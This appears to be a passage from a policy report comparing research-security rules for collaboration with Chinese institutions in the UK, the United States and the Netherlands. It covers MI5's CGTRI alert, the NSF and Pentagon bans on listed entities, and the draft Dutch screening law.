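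Dan Jarvis, the security minister, went further than MI5's call for a review. He wrote to all vice-chancellors asking them to help their staff "end all arrangements" with the institute, as ABC News reported in *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026). The two requests amount to the same thing in practice, since it is hard to see how a university could review a CGTRI project and safely continue it.

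A search of a partner's funding acknowledgements has to cover more than one name for the institute, which also appears in English as the China Academy of General Technology (CAGT) and in Chinese as 中国通用技术研究院.

China's embassy in London called the allegations fabricated, said it had lodged "solemn representations" with Britain, and urged the intelligence authorities to stop undermining educational exchanges and research cooperation. Outsiders cannot examine the intelligence behind MI5's claims about the ministry's use of CGTRI, so a university has to decide how far to trust the agency. Even a university that doubts the claims has good reason to act on the warning, because continuing could help a foreign intelligence service and lead to prosecution, while stopping means losing one source of funding among many.

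### What an academic "ought reasonably to know"

The alert changed academics' legal position without any change in the law. Before 30 September, an academic who had worked on a CGTRI project could plausibly say that no public information linked the institute to Chinese intelligence. The alert made that link public, and Wonkhe argues that anyone doing CGTRI-supported research ought now to know about it.

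Suppose a British lecturer is working with a Chinese university on software that hides short messages in photographs, and the draft paper thanks CGTRI for a grant. In August 2026 the lecturer looks up the institute and finds that it belongs to a state-owned conglomerate, as thousands of Chinese organisations do. A prosecutor would have trouble showing that the lecturer should have suspected a link to the Ministry of State Security. In October the vice-chancellor emails the alert to all staff. If the lecturer carries on, it becomes much harder to argue that they could not have known about the risk, even if they never opened the email.

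But Wonkhe's conclusion may be slightly too broad. Under the Act, what people ought to know depends on what else they know. Publication makes it easier to prove that an academic should have known about CGTRI's tie to the ministry, but a prosecutor would still have to connect the academic's project with CGTRI. An academic who had made sensible enquiries, but whose Chinese partner had concealed the source of its money, would have a much better defence. A written record of those enquiries would therefore protect the academic as well as the university.

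The alert also covers only one organisation. If the ministry uses other funders, British academics have no similar public warning about them, and CGTRI's projects could continue under a new name. Even a careful university will find it difficult to trace the money. Wonkhe points out that Britain has no national database of international research collaborations, and that even with one, it would be very hard to trace the ultimate source of an overseas partner's funds. A 2023 law on free speech in universities provides for the Office for Students, England's higher-education regulator, to monitor overseas funding, but that part of the law is not in force and deals with threats to free speech and academic freedom, not espionage.

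Checking a partner's funding also does not protect everything the partner might take. Graeme Stewart of the security company Check Point told Muncaster that universities need to know who can reach their networks, datasets, source code and AI models, and whether they would notice unusual movements of sensitive information. An openly funded partner with a clean record could still copy unpublished model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained AI system behaves) if the university had given the partner's staff access.

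### Calls for a better system

Ministers responded to the alert by telling universities to use the existing advice. A month later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *China and the UK economy* (HC 124, 2 November 2026), which describes China as a world-leading science power whose innovations British firms want to use, but also lists the transfer of sensitive technology and data among the risks China poses. The committee's response to that risk includes "better resourcing the UK's research security apparatus", the system behind the existing advice.

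The finding about lost opportunities, which Times Higher Education reported, comes from the same inquiry. The MPs' two concerns are compatible, because a university may give up on a harmless partner after waiting months for an answer, or go ahead with a risky one after receiving no useful answer. More advisers who read Chinese and understand the technology could reduce both errors. They would help less with a funder such as CGTRI if the only evidence against it were secret, unless the intelligence services also shared more of what they know.

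The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks the trouble extends well beyond research. Its *Government has failed to deliver on China promises, says BIST Committee* (2026) accuses the government of resuming closer relations with China without finishing its audit of the relationship or publishing a strategy, and describes the government's decisions as marked by "reactivity, inconsistency, and opacity". For example, after years of negotiation, ministers blocked a £1.5 billion wind-turbine factory planned by the Chinese company Ming Yang, citing unspecified national security concerns.

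The committee wants the government to make such decisions more predictable by saying which economic ties with China are off limits, which are acceptable with safeguards and which are fully permitted. These categories would cover trade and investment. A similar scheme for research would help universities to plan, but it would have to consider the partner as well as the subject, because the risk depends on both.

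Chatham House's *How the UK should protect its science and tech research* (2026), which the London think tank published shortly before the MI5 alert, makes the case for a "more systemic approach to research security". It argues that the openness and international collaboration that British universities thrive on also expose their knowledge and intellectual property to theft, unauthorised transfer and misuse by foreign states. The CGTRI case supports a systemic approach. MI5 could see that more than 100 academics had contributed to the institute's projects, while each university could see only its own few contracts and papers, where the institute might have looked like a minor funder.

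The government has promised a research security strategy, separate from the China strategy that the MPs found missing. Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has 'chilling effect' on collaboration* (2026), which reported academics' criticism of the tighter measures already in place, described the strategy as still "upcoming" on 25 September 2026. It appears not to have been published by early December. For now, a British university planning a project with a Chinese laboratory has to rely on the 2019 programme, the separate laws and any advice RCAT can give.

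## What does the United States forbid?

British universities usually decide for themselves whether to work with a Chinese partner, but in the United States the agencies that fund research increasingly make that decision. American law does not generally forbid a scientist to write an open paper with a Chinese colleague, and most of the restrictions are conditions on federal money. These conditions have become stricter in stages. At first the agencies mainly wanted to know about foreign ties. Then they began to weigh the risk of each project, and since late 2024 Congress and the agencies have moved towards bans on partners named on a government list.

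### From disclosure to risk review

The 2021 presidential memorandum on research security, NSPM-33, dealt mainly with disclosure. It directed agencies to ask every applicant about jobs and appointments (including unpaid ones abroad), other sources of research money, and membership of foreign talent programmes, through which governments recruit scientists who work in other countries. The answers let an agency see whether a scientist had promised the same work to two sponsors. The memorandum did not forbid Chinese appointments, and scientists who reported one could usually still get a grant, but those who hid one could be penalised. Georgia Tech's *Foreign Influence*, a page for the university's staff, warns that those who fail to disclose such ties may lose future funding.

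Congress went further in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Agencies may no longer fund researchers who belong to a "malign" talent programme. A programme is malign if its terms are improper and it has a sponsor that is either in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea or on the Section 1286 list. Improper terms might require the scientist to hand over intellectual property without permission, recruit colleagues or hide the arrangement from an employer. A professor who teaches a summer course in Shanghai under an ordinary contract is not in such a programme. Under the Act, agencies must not apply this rule to publishing uncontrolled science or joining open, reciprocal projects, unless a listed institution or programme ran or paid for the activity.

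The same Act contained an early ban based on a list. Companies that the Pentagon identifies as Chinese military companies under Section 1260H may not take part in anything supported by the National Science Foundation's (NSF) Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, according to NSF's *Person or entity of concern prohibition*. NSF is a major funder of basic research at universities, but this directorate helps turn research into products, so the ban did not affect most of the university research that NSF funds.

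In June 2023 the Pentagon introduced a case-by-case review of the fundamental research it funds. Reviewers use a decision matrix, a table that matches types of foreign ties with responses. They consider talent programmes, foreign funding, patents and links to listed bodies, and give recent ties more weight than old ones. A scientist who left a fellowship at Beihang ten years ago might face no conditions, while one with a paid post there now might have to resign from it, accept closer reporting or lose the award.

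NSF adopted its own version, Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST), in 2024. Reviewers asked whether the researchers had current posts or funding that raised concern, whether they had disclosed everything they should have, and whether the results had foreseeable national-security uses. Rebecca Keiser, then NSF's chief of research security and now its chief of staff, defended the approach by arguing that the country could not keep its scientific lead if it was "fixated on achieving zero risk" (Mervis, 2026, *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, in *Science*).

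The main advantage of this kind of review is that agencies can consider the subject as well as the partner, so a study of earthquakes with a Beihang geologist need not get the same answer as a study of radar. But it takes a lot of staff time, two agencies can reach different answers about the same person, and applicants can't easily predict the result. A ban takes less staff time and is easier to predict, but it doesn't distinguish between the two studies.

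### The Pentagon's ban

Congress began to replace this judgement in the defence authorisation act for 2025. Section 238 restricted Pentagon money for fundamental research that American universities do with institutions on the Section 1286 list. Section 215 of the 2026 act continued this approach, and under its 2026 policy the Pentagon no longer funds such work.

This made the consequences of being listed much more serious. Under the 2023 matrix, a tie to a listed university was a reason for concern, but the applicant could offer to end the tie or accept conditions. Now a team that wants to include a Beihang professor normally has to drop the professor or find other funding, even for a project on coral reefs.

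The Pentagon's own wording on the Section 1286 list concerns the research it pays for. Silverado, a Washington think tank, describes the list more broadly, as banning universities that receive Pentagon funding from collaborating with listed institutions. Read literally, that description would stop a university with one Pentagon grant for materials science from running a privately funded climate study with Fudan. Under the Pentagon's wording, the climate study should be outside the ban, though a cautious university might still refuse it.

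The separate Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies affects what a laboratory may use. Michigan State University's *Updated DoD/DoW §1260H List* tells researchers that the restrictions on Pentagon-funded work cover equipment they already own as well as new purchases, and that they will need to stop using listed companies' technologies and services. This could be a problem for AI researchers because the list includes Alibaba, whose Qwen models many laboratories download and study. It is unclear whether a freely downloadable model counts as a listed company's technology, so a team with Pentagon funding should ask before building experiments on one.

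### The National Science Foundation's letter

On 8 July 2026, NSF followed the Pentagon by announcing a ban on using NSF money for collaboration with bodies on a set of government lists, in *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (letter number 26-022). Universities have a strong financial reason to comply. For example, NSF is the University of Kentucky's second-largest federal funder and provided $37.3 million in the 2026 financial year, according to the university's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*.

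The ban would apply to both the organisation that receives an award and the award's "senior/key personnel". According to the law firm Steptoe's briefing *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, this group extends beyond the lead investigators and generally includes anyone whom the approved proposal identifies as key or whose CV the university submitted with it.

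An organisation could not spend NSF money on research whose purpose is to collaborate with a restricted entity or its employees. Key personnel could not collaborate with a restricted entity or its employees on research funded by their award. During the award, they also could not hold a position at a restricted entity or accept research support from one, even if it was unrelated to the funded research. An American seismologist with an honorary chair at Beihang would therefore have to give up the chair or the NSF grant. The University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* tells staff that unpaid, part-time and voluntary posts count.

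Rochester also points out that this affects former students. If a doctoral student did half the experiments for an NSF-funded paper, graduated and took a job at Harbin Institute of Technology, their old supervisor could not continue the project with them, even though it began when both worked at the same American university.

The wording leaves a gap for junior staff. A postdoctoral researcher who is not among the key personnel might help a colleague at a listed university with one experiment. The second rule does not bind the postdoc personally. The first applies to research whose "purpose" is collaboration, and helping with one experiment may not fit that description. A university would be unwise to rely on that reading until NSF publishes the final text.

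#### Certifications and false claims

When a university submits a proposal, its signing official and all key personnel would have to certify that they comply. The university would also have to make sure key personnel know the rules, and to find and deal with any prohibited activity before spending the money.

NSF had already added research security certifications to its proposals on 2 December 2025 (NSF, 2025). The new certification is harder to get right, because scientists know whether they have joined a talent programme but may not know that a co-author has a second job, or that the co-author's employer was added to one of the lists last month.

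A false certification could lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the main civil law against defrauding the federal government. Steptoe notes that the Act covers reckless false statements as well as deliberate ones. Damages can be three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, and a whistleblower who brings a case may receive part of the money. In a 2012 case about a federal training grant at Cornell's medical college, an appeals court counted all the money the government had paid under false renewal applications as a loss, even though the college had spent it on training.

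Recklessness requires more than an honest mistake. A university would have a reasonable defence if it searched for Xi'an Jiaotong University and missed it because the Pentagon had misspelled the name, but not if it certified fifty proposals a year without checking any foreign co-authors. Steptoe therefore recommends that universities have a central office review grant applications rather than leave them to individual professors.

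#### The lists in Appendix A

NSF put the lists in Appendix A of its letter. There are twelve, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. Steptoe says the agencies responsible for them are the Departments of War, Commerce, the Treasury, State and Homeland Security, the Federal Communications Commission, and Customs and Border Protection.

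NSF justifies the ban by saying that the government has already found that these bodies' behaviour warrants restrictions, so reducing the risk of an individual project is "not sufficient". This argument is strong for the Section 1286 list, which the Pentagon compiles to protect research. It is much weaker for the communications commission's list, which deals with the security of telecommunications equipment and services. The officials who put a maker of surveillance cameras on that list did not consider whether writing papers with its mathematicians would be dangerous. NSF would nevertheless apply the ban equally to bodies on any of the lists.

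#### What counts as collaboration?

NSF has not defined "collaboration". Steptoe advises universities to consider joint publications, visiting scholars, shared data and multi-institution projects. It says even buying a standard research tool from a listed company might fall under the policy, because NSF's letter mentions contracts. That seems an unlikely reading of "research in collaboration".

Under a cautious working definition of collaboration adopted by Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), researchers should assume they are collaborating with a listed body if they write a paper from NSF-funded work with one of its employees, share unpublished data or software with it for joint research, or name its staff as co-investigators. They should also consult the university before submitting a paper that acknowledges support involving a listed body.

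The hardest cases involve little or no joint work. According to *美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (Guancha 观察者网, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of the *Science* report, research advocates want NSF to say whether the ban covers public discussion at a conference, or a shared byline when the authors worked independently. Kevin Wozniak of COGR, an association of American research universities, said co-authorship does not always amount to collaboration, but that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) treats it as one factor.

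NIH, which funds medical research, has separately tightened its rules. *多所中国高校被封杀，将禁止几乎所有科研合作！美国再出新规* (DXY 丁香园, 2026), an article from a Chinese medical website, reports that in April 2025 NIH stopped institutions in China and five other countries from using its controlled-access databases. The article adds that in 2026 NIH told some grant holders they needed advance approval for any paper with an author at a foreign institution, even if all the research took place in the United States.

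### When a lawful paper breaches a grant

The export-control exemption for open fundamental research applies even when the partner is on the Entity List. Beihang has been on that list since 2001, but an American does not need a licence to write an open paper with a professor there.

The exemption has several limits:

- It covers results but generally not what goes into the research. A laboratory may need a licence to give a Chinese colleague controlled technical data from a company, even if the colleague is visiting the United States and the resulting paper will be public.
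- It does not cover physical goods. Sending a controlled chip or sensor to China can require a licence whatever the team plans to publish.
- A sponsor's power to veto publication removes it. A short delay so that the sponsor can check for its own confidential information does not.
- It does not cover software or model weights that the team means to keep secret. Whether these need a licence depends on what they are and who receives them.

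Treasury sanctions are separate from export controls, so the exemption does not protect against them. Another rule restricts the personal help that Americans may give to Chinese military intelligence, even when the technology involved is uncontrolled.

A paper can pass all these tests under export law, which regulates what reaches the foreign partner, and still breach a grant condition on what the funder's money supports. Suppose an American computer scientist and a Chinese professor run experiments together on how people trick language models into giving dangerous advice, and publish everything.

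| Circumstances | Export licence | NSF's planned ban |
|---|---|---|
| NSF grant, professor at Beihang | Not needed | Breach |
| NSF grant, professor at Tsinghua with no other post | Not needed | No breach |
| Private money only, professor at Beihang | Not needed | No breach |
| NSF grant, professor at Beihang, and the American sends a controlled chip | Needed | Breach |

The American in the third row could even hold an NSF grant on another subject, as long as Beihang gave them no position or research support. But keeping the two projects separate can be difficult. If a student paid from the NSF grant spends a month on the Beihang experiments, NSF could reasonably say that its money supported those experiments.

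In *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, Hu (胡定坤, 2026) calls the ban an arbitrary extension of the lists. Hu argues that the Entity List cannot restrict joint papers on published fundamental research, that the Section 1260H list only keeps companies out of the American military's supply chain, and that the communications commission's list only keeps products off the American market.

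Hu is largely right about what the lists did on their own. But a funder may set conditions stricter than export law, and UCSF tells its researchers that federal sponsors may use the lists to do so. Hu is wrong that the Section 1260H list had no bearing on civilian research, since Congress had used it in 2022 to bar companies from one NSF directorate. The commentary does not mention the Section 1286 list, which is specifically about research.

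### Does the ban cover nearly all Chinese institutions?

Press reports suggested that hardly any collaboration would survive the NSF ban. Mervis's headline referred to "most" collaborations with Chinese scientists. In *Research at Risk*, which attacks the policy, former White House science official Koizumi (2026) quotes the headline as "almost all" and says it sums up the policy well. By contrast, an American Institute of Physics (AIP) notice quoted in NCURA's *NSF to Bar Research Collaborations with Restricted Foreign Entities* says the lists include "many Chinese companies" and "some Chinese universities".

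AIP describes the lists more accurately. The Section 1286 list has 130 entries, while China has roughly 1,300 institutions that award bachelor's degrees. Even if every entry were a separate university, the list would cover only about a tenth of those institutions. The Entity List adds others, including Sichuan University and Sun Yat-sen University, but some, such as Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical University, are on both lists.

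The Section 1286 list also omits some of the most important institutions, including Peking University. Guancha, following *Science*, reports that Tsinghua is not restricted either, although it recently recruited Omar Yaghi, a 2025 Nobel laureate in chemistry, from the University of California, Berkeley. An American with an NSF grant could therefore still work with Yaghi at Tsinghua under the planned ban.

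DXY found no university-level entry for Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang, but Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong are both on the current Section 1286 list. DXY may have used an older version. Anyone planning a project with Zhejiang University should therefore check the lists rather than rely on the article.

Many entries cover only part of a larger organisation. The United States added the National Time Service Center, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to the Entity List for acquiring American goods to support military space activities (Federal Register, 2025). This entry does not restrict the academy's more than a hundred other institutes. Likewise, where the Pentagon has listed only a university laboratory, most of the university's scientists would not be employees of a listed body.

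Counting institutions understates the effect, because a university such as Shanghai Jiao Tong produces far more research with American partners than a provincial teaching college, which may produce none. A better measure would be the share of NSF-funded joint papers with an author at a listed body, which is almost certainly well above a tenth. But that share would have to be extremely high to justify "almost all", given that Tsinghua and Peking are among the country's leading research universities.

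The lists could grow, however. Denis Simon, a former executive vice-chancellor of Duke Kunshan University, fears that the policy will let John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, have anyone he likes put on them, according to Guancha. Moolenaar can't add a name by himself, but Congress can. The defence act for 2026 added companies to the Section 1260H list and directed the Pentagon to consider adding companies on that list to other lists, according to the Association of American Universities' inventory of research security laws. Names are also easier to add to the Entity List than to remove, because the committee of officials that runs it can add them by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove them.

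"Almost all" does fit a separate proposal from the White House budget office. According to Koizumi, it would bar federally funded researchers from collaborating with anyone at an institution in a covered country, starting with China, "list or no list". That would include American scientists who work there. The proposal would also forbid the collaboration with Yaghi.

### What was in force in December 2026

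The Pentagon's ban was in force, but NSF's apparently was not. NSF's ban was to start with either a new edition of its grant rules, the Guidance on Financial Assistance, or a new purchasing policy. Georgia Tech and Rochester both told their staff to expect it on 1 October 2026, but the new guidance was still in draft when that date passed.

NSF's draft contained much more than the ban on listed bodies. *ED, NSF Move to Implement Elements of Pending OMB Grant Proposal* (2026), a notice from the American Council on Education, reports that the council and 24 other associations asked NSF in August to leave out provisions that came from the budget office, including wider limits on foreign collaboration. NSF has since removed the provisions that rested only on the budget office's proposal, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from the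 American Institute of Biological Sciences. The ban on listed bodies has its own basis in the July letter, so it probably remains part of NSF's plans.

NSF aims to start the ban in the 2027 financial year, which ends on 30 September 2027. Zhang (2026), in *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill*, reported that NSF had indicated it would hold a second round of public comment before then. Steptoe could not tell whether the ban would reach existing awards, but noted that agencies often apply new requirements only to new proposals and some renewals. A university planning a three-year project in December 2026 should still check whether its partner is on the lists, because the ban could take effect during the project.

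The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published its wider proposal on 29 May 2026 as part of a rewrite of the rules for all federal grants. It wanted the new rules to take effect by 1 October, but Congress prevented this in a temporary funding law, which President Trump signed on 2 September, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Section 157 of that law bars OMB from issuing the rule, or any substantially similar one, through 11 December.

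On 5 December, the block on the proposal therefore had only six days left. *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, a campaign page, warned in early December that none of the funding bills before Congress would extend it. Zhang reported that Russell Vought, the office's director, did not plan to put the rule into effect before 1 January. Agencies normally publish a rule 30 days before it takes effect, so if the block lapsed and the office published the rule on 12 December, it would normally take effect about 11 January 2027. AIBS also wants Congress to make clear that section 157 covers other agencies, some of which are writing parts of the proposal into their own policies.

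Congress has also considered a government-wide ban. The House included the first attempt, Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act, in its version of the defence act for 2026. The bill would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had collaborated with institutions tied to China or other adversaries during the previous five years, so a scientist could have lost a grant over a paper that broke no rule when it was published. Peter Michelson, a Stanford physicist, organised a protest by hundreds of the university's academics, and negotiators dropped the measure from the final act in December 2025.

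Moolenaar tried again on 19 May 2026 with a narrower bill, the SIRA Act (H.R. 8901). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026) would ban the use of any federal research award for collaboration with a body on a restricted list or with an individual "associated with" one. It has no five-year rule. It names fourteen lists, including one of companies linked to Uyghur forced labour, and lets the president and three cabinet secretaries designate others, among them lists made for human-rights reasons. If the bill became law, the ban could apply to a company because of how it treats people in China, even if the company had no connection with the military.

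The SIRA Act would also settle most of the questions NSF has left open. Its definition of collaboration includes joint projects, co-authorship, shared data and software, personnel exchanges and joint supervision of students. The Act does not define when an individual is "associated with" a listed body, which might cover a visiting lecturer or a doctoral student as well as an employee. The White House science office would have to settle such questions in guidance.

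The head of an agency could waive the ban for a single project if the waiver was necessary for national security. The agency head could also grant a waiver if the collaboration was essential to a clearly defined scientific, public-health or security purpose that the agency could not reasonably achieve without it. The agency would then have 30 days to tell Congress who had received the waiver and why.

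The Senate version of the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, S. 4525, opens with almost the same prohibition. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Supporters also tried to add the ban to the next defence act, the route that had failed for the SAFE Research Act. Their amendment of 16 June 2026, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), uses the SIRA Act's definition of a restricted list. If Congress adopted it, the ban could become law without a separate vote on the SIRA Act.

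## How do the Dutch and EU rules work?

American agencies increasingly use lists to decide whether a Chinese partner is acceptable. The Netherlands publishes no list of foreign universities to avoid, so a Dutch university normally decides for itself. It can consult the *National knowledge security guidelines* (2022), which ministries, the intelligence services and the main research bodies wrote together. Their motto is "open where possible, protected where necessary". The same parties published a revised version in July 2026. Since 2022, education ministers have tried to introduce a law under which the state would vet individual researchers, but no such law exists yet.

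### The Dutch definition

In the 2022 guidelines, knowledge security mainly means preventing transfers of sensitive knowledge and technology that would damage Dutch security or the country's ability to innovate. It also covers covert foreign influence on universities, including pressure that leads people to censor themselves, and ethical problems in work with countries that do not respect fundamental rights. The guidelines give the example of a Dutch researcher who helps develop technology that a government could use to oppress its own citizens.

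In spring 2025 the universities and the government agreed on a more exact wording in *Indicatoren voor Risico-inschatting Internationale Samenwerkingen Kennisveiligheid* (2025), a set of risk indicators that supplements the guidelines. The new wording keeps all three parts and describes the last as "ethical or integrity violations", in which state actors use knowledge and technology to violate or undermine Dutch and European values and treaties. A Dutch university that checks only for military ties therefore misses part of what the official term covers. KNAW, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, has complained that people often use the term confusingly and wants every discussion of it to include all three parts.

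The 2025 wording is limited to misuse by states. Suppose a Dutch laboratory helps a Chinese company build software that predicts which factory workers will organise a strike. The definition clearly covers the harm if the police buy the software, but it doesn't clearly cover it if only private employers do, even though the harm to the workers may be just as great.

### What a university assesses

The indicators are questions for a university to answer before it signs an agreement with a foreign organisation. They are not binding, but the government and the universities meant them as a common minimum, so that institutions would judge similar risks in similar ways.

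The university first checks whether the project is legal. It may not transfer technology to anyone on an EU or UN sanctions list, and it needs a customs licence to export items that the EU's dual-use regulation controls. A government task force helps universities comply with sanctions on passing certain knowledge to North Korea, Iran, Belarus and Russia. China is not among those countries, so the main legal check for most Chinese partners is export control. As in Britain, export control exempts basic research and public information.

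The university next checks the partner's affiliations over at least the past five years, or ten if there is reason to look further back. It asks whether the partner has had ties to a military organisation outside the EU that poses a threat, and whether the partner's country runs an offensive cyber programme against Dutch and Western interests. It also considers whether a state might be acting through an organisation in a friendly country.

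The university then looks at the subject, asking whether the work involves sensitive technology that is not yet public and whether it aims to develop something for the military, the police or the intelligence services. Asking about the police is useful because the American lists are a poor guide to police ties. Fundamental research lowers the risk but does not remove it, especially if somebody already has a risky application in mind.

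Under the heading of ethics, the university asks whether anyone could use the results or data in ways that conflict with human rights. Data can put people at risk even if the technology is harmless. For example, if a repressive government obtains interviews with members of a persecuted minority, it may punish the interviewees.

The indicators have no score or pass mark. One risk does not rule out a project, but several together may. The university has to weigh the risks against the benefits and any safeguards.

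The indicators list China, along with Iran, North Korea and Russia, as a country to examine closely because of the threats that the intelligence services describe. But the 2026 revision of the guidelines calls for a "country-neutral and non-discriminatory" approach, as Ad Valvas' *Guideline* (2026) reported. The two are compatible if a partner's country determines how closely a university examines a collaboration but doesn't determine its decision. The indicators support that reading because they leave direction on whole countries to the government.

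### How a case moves through a university

Ad Valvas reports that final responsibility lies with a university's executive board. The 2022 guidelines recommend that one board member take charge of knowledge security, advised by a team of specialists. They also recommend a central record of sensitive partnerships, funding, foreign doctoral students and visiting researchers. Without such a record, five departments could each accept a small grant from the same sponsor, and nobody would notice how much the university depended on it.

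Most cases start within universities. At TU Delft, the researchers who bring in newcomers have done most of the screening since 2022, according to Delta's *A new nationwide screening for knowledge security will be introduced*. They can ask the university's knowledge security team for advice, and the team also makes some checks itself. VU Amsterdam's *Knowledge Security* describes a more formal process, with mandatory questions about a new project's partner, topic, data and funding.

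Suppose a Delft robotics professor wants to host a Chinese doctoral student for eighteen months to work on how small drones avoid each other in flight. The Chinese state funds the scholarship, and a supervisor in China chose the topic. The professor finds nothing worrying in the student's publications, but the advisory team notices that the scholarship matches one of the official warning signs, a stay of less than two years with the topic and supervision from the home country. The team asks whether the student's university has military ties and whether the drone methods are already public. If the answers leave real doubt, the guidelines suggest a stricter analysis and a decision at a higher level.

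As at Cambridge, the professor who wants the work to go ahead does the first check, so the advisory team is a safeguard only if the professor chooses to consult it or the university requires this.

A university can also consult the government's advice desk, which opened in early 2022, about its doubts. According to RVO's *National Contact Point for Knowledge Security*, the desk is part of the Netherlands Enterprise Agency and coordinates each question with the relevant ministries. The intelligence services also contribute, and the university receives a single answer. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (2026) reports that the desk gave more than 640 pieces of advice in four years, or about three a week.

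The desk gives advice only on request, and the advice is not binding. It has no authority to advise on individuals, so in the drone case it could discuss the student's university but not the student. *Evaluation Knowledge Security Desk* (2026), which the research firm Dialogic wrote for the government, found that the desk had done much to raise awareness, but that experienced universities now considered its advice rather generic. The ministry plans to give the desk more expertise in sanctions, export law and sensitive technology, and to let it warn universities without being asked.

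A university decides whether to enter a collaboration, but the ministry says it will use its existing powers to intervene if the cabinet sees a risk to national security.

### The draft screening law

In April 2025 Eppo Bruins, then the Dutch education minister, published a draft Knowledge Security Screening Act (*Wet screening kennisveiligheid*). Under the draft, each university would identify the laboratories, projects and courses in which people could gain access to sensitive technology. It could designate one of these only if outsiders could not reach the technology there. Anyone who wanted to start research, teaching, technical support or study in a designated laboratory, project or course would first need a government decision.

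Justis, the screening agency of the justice ministry, would carry out the checks. The government would have four weeks to decide and could take four more, not counting time spent waiting for missing information. It could consult criminal records, intelligence and public sources. If the government objected, the university would have to refuse the person access, and could be fined in the highest category of Dutch criminal law if it didn't.

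The screening would apply to people of every nationality, including the Dutch, whereas Britain's scheme for foreign researchers exempts citizens of many allied countries. According to the Dutch government's *Screening for researchers wising to handle sensitive knowledge*, officials expected about 8,000 screenings a year. Delta reports that the screening would affect about 40% of researchers who take jobs in science and technology, and that master's students would be the largest group.

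The draft limits what the government may consider:

- whether the person is under sanctions
- personal conduct or circumstances that raise doubts about security
- ties to a state that is known to be seeking sensitive technology from Dutch institutions, or influence by such a state
- relevant criminal offences
- failure to cooperate with the screening.

The draft's list of sensitive technologies includes machine learning, deep learning, generative AI, general-purpose AI, reinforcement learning and language processing, which together cover nearly everything an AI laboratory does. The draft normally excludes basic research with no specific application in view. To be covered, the technology must also either have wide uses in vital or security-related processes or be potentially essential to the armed forces, the police or the intelligence services. Screening would probably not apply to a mathematician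 who studies why large neural networks learn, but it would apply to an engineer who trains them to steer groups of drones.

The draft law covers only part of the Dutch definition of knowledge security. It aims to prevent risks to national security and breaches of international restrictions, and none of the factors it allows the government to consider concerns human rights abroad. If a researcher planned to return home and build a system for tracking Uyghurs that posed no danger to the Netherlands, the government would have no clear ground to object.

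### Objections and replies

KNAW opposed the law even before the 2025 draft, when the plan was to screen only researchers from outside the EU. It called systematic screening of large groups imprecise and almost impossible to carry out. It also argued that the law could lead to discrimination, and that a list of disciplines would create a false sense of security because knowledge can leak in other ways. KNAW preferred to judge each case separately and to strengthen the guidelines and the advice desk.

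The 2025 draft addressed the complaint about nationality but not most of the others. The universities titled their formal response *Zware lasten, schijn van veiligheid* (2025), or "heavy burdens, semblance of security". Caspar van den Berg, who chairs the universities' association UNL, told Delta that the number of screenings would be unworkable and would make the country unattractive to foreign talent without guaranteeing greater security. UNL wanted the government to let the existing desk advise on individuals instead.

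Rianne Letschert, then on the board of Maastricht University, was another opponent. She told the broadcaster NOS that universities already protected sensitive knowledge adequately and called it naive to believe regulation could eliminate every risk, according to Delta's *No knowledge security screening for businesses, cabinet decides*. She later became education minister and took over responsibility for the bill.

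Letschert conceded much of the critics' case in the Dutch government's *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 11 June. She concluded that the broad screening in the draft was "not feasible". The draft did not show precisely enough where screening was necessary, so there might be far more than 8,000 cases, with long delays. She also accepted that screening achieves little if a university and a company share a technology but only the university's staff are screened. The economics ministry had already dropped its own plan to screen company staff, which could have involved thousands of firms.

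Letschert also found a problem with how the draft would designate sensitive laboratories. Universities would legally have to publish their decisions, which would show foreign intelligence services where to look. She now wants the government to choose the laboratories. But this requires people who understand both the latest science and the security risks, and she admitted that the government could not currently bring enough of them together.

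Letschert did not accept every objection. On privacy, she said the Dutch data protection authority's advice gave her confidence that the draft had struck a good balance. In response to the argument that knowledge leaks in other ways, the government says screening was only meant to be the last part of a wider policy and cannot remove all risk. Letschert also insists that doing nothing is not an option. Universities will receive €80 million up to 2031 for physical and digital protection, on top of an earlier €17.6 million.

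The cabinet promised in its coalition agreement to screen researchers and doctoral students from outside the EU, but Letschert told parliament that a law limited to them would not survive a legal challenge. The government must therefore either screen Dutch and other EU citizens too or find a different approach.

### Where the bill stands

The Netherlands had no general screening law in early December 2026, and a bill to create one had not reached parliament. Letschert wrote in a letter of 30 October, the Dutch government's *Stand van zaken haalbaarheidsanalyse screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), that she was studying whether a narrower version of the bill would work. It would cover fewer technologies and perhaps only researchers, not master's students, according to Vox's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026). She is also considering requiring universities to run their own access policies instead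 of government screening. She hopes to tell parliament in spring 2027 whether the narrower version is feasible.

Before the draft appeared, Justis said it was too busy to start screening before 2028 (Ad Valvas' *Screening of foreign students and researchers still years away*). Bruins nevertheless aimed for mid-2027. Justis has since said it could do the work if the government changed parts of the bill, allowed a limited and gradual start, and provided secure systems and enough money. There is now no official start date. Even 2028 looks optimistic, because the feasibility study will run into 2027 and a bill must still pass through parliament.

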